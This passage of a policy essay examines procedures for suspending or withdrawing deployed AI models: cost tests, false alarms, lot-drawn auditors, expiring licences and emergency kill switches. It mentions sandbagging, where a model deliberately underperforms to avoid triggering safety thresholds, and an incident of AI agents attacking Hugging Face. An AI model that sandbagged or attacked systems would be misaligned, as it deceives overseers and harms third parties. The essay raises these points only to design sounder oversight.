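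Even if removal passes the test, a milder measure may do better. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists five ways to correct a model already in service: restricting certain users, limiting how often people can use it, disabling particular capabilities, forbidding particular uses, and shutting it down. Suppose that disabling one capability would prevent 80 per cent of an expected $100 million in damage and cost $5 million, for a net benefit of $75 million. Full withdrawal would prevent another $10 million of damage but cost another $45 million, reducing the net benefit to $40 million. A developer can disable a single capability only if it has prepared to do so. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) urged developers to become able to remove a single feature or a whole model quickly, while limiting disruption.

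### The problem of false alarms

Nobody knows the value of p for a particular model, so officials have to rely on tests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. A government that removed every flagged model would remove 9 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones.

A more accurate test would help, but perhaps less than expected. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) has suggested that a law on exporting risky models might take effect only once an automated system could identify them with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent each. Even with a test that accurate, half the models removed in this example would be harmless.

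| Test | Dangerous models removed | Harmless models removed | Share of removed models that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| The same, followed by a second test of equal quality on the flagged models | about 8 | 2 or 3 | 77% |
| Catches 99% and wrongly flags 1% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

Removal can be worthwhile even when a high share of alarms are false. At $50 million each, the removals in the first row would cost about $2.9 billion. They would be worthwhile if each of the nine dangerous models would otherwise have caused more than about $325 million of preventable damage.

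The second row suggests a compromise, in which a first alarm leads to a short suspension and only a second test can justify a longer one. But the two tests together miss about two dangerous models instead of one. The calculation assumes that the tests fail for unrelated reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly to avoid triggering a safety threshold. A model that does this in one test may well do it in the next, so the second test should be of a different kind.

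Testing only the most advanced models also helps if danger is concentrated among them. If 5 of the 20 strongest models were dangerous, the first test would catch four or five of them and, on average, flag less than one harmless model.

### A rule modelled on ostracism

In *Should we revive the ancient practice of ostracism?* (Justice Everywhere), the political theorist Alexandru Volacu develops Anthoula Malkopoulou's proposal for a modern form of ostracism as a defence against anti-democratic politicians. Citizens would vote at fixed intervals, and a ban would require high turnout, a supermajority or both. Each vote could bar only one person or a few from running for office, for a limited period, and they would not have to leave the country.

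An independent board could vote every three months on whether any AI model might need to be suspended. A yearly vote like the Athenian one would be too slow, since newer models replace leading ones so quickly. If the board voted yes, it would hear evidence for four weeks and then vote again. Suspension would require two-thirds of its members to agree on a single model. The suspension would last 90 days, and the developer would have to preserve the weights. The model would then return automatically unless the board found new evidence against it.

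The two-thirds requirement would make it harder for two rivals to combine against a third, as Nicias and Alcibiades may have done against Hyperbolus, but it would offer less protection to a developer that nearly everyone disliked. Volacu's strongest objection to reviving ostracism is that a supermajority might use it against politicians who speak for an unpopular minority. The board should therefore have to publish the danger it found and the standard it applied, and a court should be able to check whether it treated comparable models alike.

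Governments may also use such a power against their critics. Winter and Bullock think the US government did something like this in its dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, when it appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company for a lawful negotiating position. They also point out that a government might need these same measures in a real emergency. Taking the power away altogether would therefore be risky, but officials who buy AI models or are in a dispute with a developer should have no vote on suspending its models.

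Vague criteria make this kind of abuse easier. In Iran, an unelected council vets candidates partly for their commitment to religious values, and rejected candidates cannot appeal. In 2021, the council approved seven of the more than 600 people who applied to run for president. Ginsburg and colleagues prefer precise rules for this reason, and consider a standard such as "good character" especially dangerous when an agency or a court applies it. "Unacceptable risk" would be just as vague unless the law specified which risks count.

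Competitors are another danger, because they have the skill to find flaws in a model and may gain its customers if it is withdrawn. Amazon, whose report led to the June 2026 order, invests in Anthropic but also makes its own AI models. A competitor's report should be enough to start an inquiry, but the board should act only if independent testers can reproduce the result. The testers should also try the same task on the competitor's own models, which would discourage complaints about abilities that every leading model shares and give the board an estimate of r.

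Limiting the board to one target can block worthwhile removals. Suppose three models share the dangerous ability in the first example. Removing one would prevent $10 million of expected damage but cost $50 million. Removing all three might prevent $90 million but would cost at least $150 million. Neither is worthwhile, so the limit does no harm. But if the attack would do $30 billion of damage, removing all three would prevent $270 million of expected damage and be worth the cost, and the limit would forbid it. In that case a legislature should set a general rule for all models with the ability. Letting the board name as many models as it liked would be riskier, and Volacu blames the lack of a limit on targets for the failure of petalism in Syracuse.

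Any fixed term will be too long for some cases and too short for others. Ginsburg and colleagues accept this because a mistaken temporary ban does less damage than a mistaken permanent one, and people are more likely to obey a temporary ban. But officials can keep extending a temporary measure, as the Czech Republic did with a law barring people linked to the former communist regime from public posts. An AI suspension should therefore have a maximum total length, and each extension should need more votes than the last.

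### Drawing evaluators and citizens by lot

A board needs good evidence to decide well, and developers often choose who tests their models. The best evidence for choosing testers at random comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to submit yearly audits but hired and paid the auditors themselves. Many audits cost less than taking the readings properly would have.

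*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random to half of the plants and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Another agency made unannounced visits to recheck a sample of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

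Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do so. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, mainly at the dirtiest. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment achieved without the central payment and the rechecks, and an AI version should include all the changes.

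*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns against letting companies choose their auditors, and calls for auditors to be paid in ways that do not make them depend on the companies they assess. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them own shares in leading AI companies. The paper would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

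Suppose a public body draws three evaluators by lot from a list of ten, and three of the ten secretly favour the developer. The chance that the developer's supporters form a majority of the panel is 18 per cent. If six of the ten favour the developer, the chance is 67 per cent. Drawing lots reduces the influence of a small group, but it cannot correct for a list that one side controls, as happened in Florence under the Medici.

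AI developers could indirectly influence who qualifies for the list. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models, and researchers who probe them risk losing that access or facing legal threats. If only friendly evaluators can gain experience, only they will qualify. The body that holds the draw should therefore also control access, and the law should protect evaluators who report bad news.

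Experts can estimate p and r, but they have no special authority on how much disruption the public should accept in return for more safety. A citizens' panel could advise on that. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that some algorithms that draw panels from volunteers choose from only a few possible panels, so certain volunteers' chances of selection can be closely linked. Its method makes the draw as random as quotas for traits such as age and sex allow, which leaves less room for improper reasons to influence who is chosen.

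But even a perfect draw cannot correct for who volunteers. People who love or fear AI may be more willing to give up their weekends to discuss it, and a developer could urge its users to accept any invitation. Organisers could reduce this bias by paying members well and by asking volunteers about their views on AI before the draw, so that the panel's mix of views also resembles the public's.

### Permission that expires

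Under a different rule, based on term limits, a developer could offer an advanced model for a year, after which the developer's permission would lapse unless a regulator renewed it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a similar limit on AI decision-making, modeled on emergency powers that governments lose unless a legislature renews them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a way for safety certificates to lapse sooner. A certificate would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and would lose some or all of its force when one of them changed materially. Aviation has a similar rule, but AI companies change their products far more often, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should count.

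Winter and Bullock note that under the EU AI Act it is often unclear whether modifying a model creates a new one. Developers could exploit this uncertainty by renaming a model to get a new expiry date, much as members of banned parties in Turkey repeatedly formed new parties under slightly different names. To prevent this, the expiry date should apply to the weights and to anything the developer derives from them, whatever the name. A developer could still train a near-copy from scratch, so a new model that performs almost identically in tests should inherit the old date. Repairs that only strengthen safeguards should not trigger a new review, because developers might otherwise put them off.

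The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Officials can remove a model by doing nothing if permission lapses, but the time limit has little effect if permission continues indefinitely. The law could give a developer that applied on time a single extension of, say, 60 days, and let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

Deciding which models need permission is also difficult. California's vetoed 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that an agency should define the most advanced models and update the definition regularly. This conflicts with Ginsburg and colleagues' preference for fixed rules, since an official who can change the definition can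 also use it to target one company. A law could reconcile the two by letting the agency change the definition only at set times, and never for a model already under review.

The cost of the reviews is another reason to limit them to the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit, $1 million or more for a deeper one, and several million dollars a year for continuous checks. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford this, but a small competitor may not be able to. Winter and Bullock would go further and oppose any licensing system that makes developers prove a model safe before they build it. A renewal rule is milder because the model has already been in use, so the regulator can look at what happened.

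### Emergencies

A quarterly vote would be too slow to stop a model that was breaking into hospital computers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. According to Lieu's office, the Homeland Security secretary would decide when to intervene, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for defying an order. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that businesses relying on these models would face a new risk of sudden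 interruption.

Short suspensions are easier to justify because they give testers time to learn more. In the first example, a 90-day withdrawal cost $50 million, or about $8 million for every two weeks. Suppose the 1 per cent is the chance that the model has a flaw that would lead to the attack, and that two weeks of testing would show whether it does. A government that suspended the model for two weeks, and extended the suspension only if testers found the flaw, would impose an average cost of about $8 million and still prevent $90 million of expected damage. Real tests are less conclusive, but the saving is large enough to leave considerable room for error.

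An emergency order could therefore expire after 14 days. Officials would have to name the model and describe the danger in writing, giving any secret details to a judge. They would also have to hear from the developer within a few days. Only a court could extend the order, and officials could not issue a second one on the same evidence. Rome put similar limits on its early dictators.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers, which they call "a double-edged sword since antiquity", out of their proposals. Their colleague Mackenzie Arnold argued in August 2026 that governments need "well-defined" ways to respond before the next serious incident. The two positions are compatible if the law defines existing powers more precisely instead of adding to them. The June order showed that officials without a suitable procedure will use whatever power they have.

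### How the existing proposals compare

In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Van Beek (2025) proposes that every advanced AI system have an off-switch that halts it automatically when it behaves dangerously, so that only a person can restart it. The most capable systems would have a dead-man's switch, which triggers when an expected signal fails to arrive. The chips that run certain models would likewise stop working unless authorised servers kept renewing their licences.

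Winter and Bullock would postpone most restrictions and spend heavily on preparing governments to make good decisions later. They want developers to report test results, and they want more experts in government and better protection for whistleblowers. They also favour "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

| Proposal | What would lead to removal | Who would decide | Main weakness |
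|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clauses (Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues) | A deadline passes without renewal | Whoever holds the power to renew | Renewal can become routine |
| Radical optionality (Winter and Bullock) | Mostly left for later | Better-informed officials | It gives little guidance on when to remove a model |
| Automatic off-switches (Van Beek) | The system detects dangerous behaviour or misses a signal | A machine, then the person who restarts the system | False alarms, and the power of whoever controls the signal |
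| AI Kill Switch Act | An emergency, such as loss of control | The Homeland Security secretary | One official could misuse it |
| Safeguards for barring politicians (Ginsburg and colleagues) | A clear threat to democracy | Agencies and courts | It needs adapting, since a model is not a person |

An automatic switch is free of personal grudges, but it can make many mistakes in a short time. If it checked a model's behaviour a million times a day and gave one false alarm per million checks, it would halt a harmless model about once a day. Staff would soon learn to restart the model without investigating. Switches built into chips raise a more serious problem, because anyone who controlled the authorising servers could disable every model that depended on them, including those of political opponents.

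Radical optionality fits well with the cost test, because better information improves the estimates of p and r, and most of its measures place little burden on developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a US reporting rule, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. But a government could follow all their advice and still have no fair procedure for suspending a model.

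Ginsburg and colleagues offer the most complete set of safeguards, although most of the politicians they discuss faced bans for something they had allegedly done. Removing a model that has done nothing wrong should require at least as careful a procedure, for the sake of the people who use it. They prefer judging individuals to judging groups, which for AI would mean suspending a particular model rather than everything its developer makes. They also think it works better to decide separately whether to remove an official and whether to bar him from future office. A regulator could likewise suspend a model quickly and leave any penalty for the developer to a court.

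They favour having several routes to disqualification, but warn that officials will exploit the differences between them. Pakistan's constitution bars people convicted of certain serious crimes from office for five years, yet its Supreme Court has used a vaguer clause to bar officials for life over similar conduct. A careful rule for suspending AI models would have the same weakness if a government could still use export controls to get the same result without a hearing. The law that created the rule would also have to prohibit using export controls this way, at least for models already in public use.
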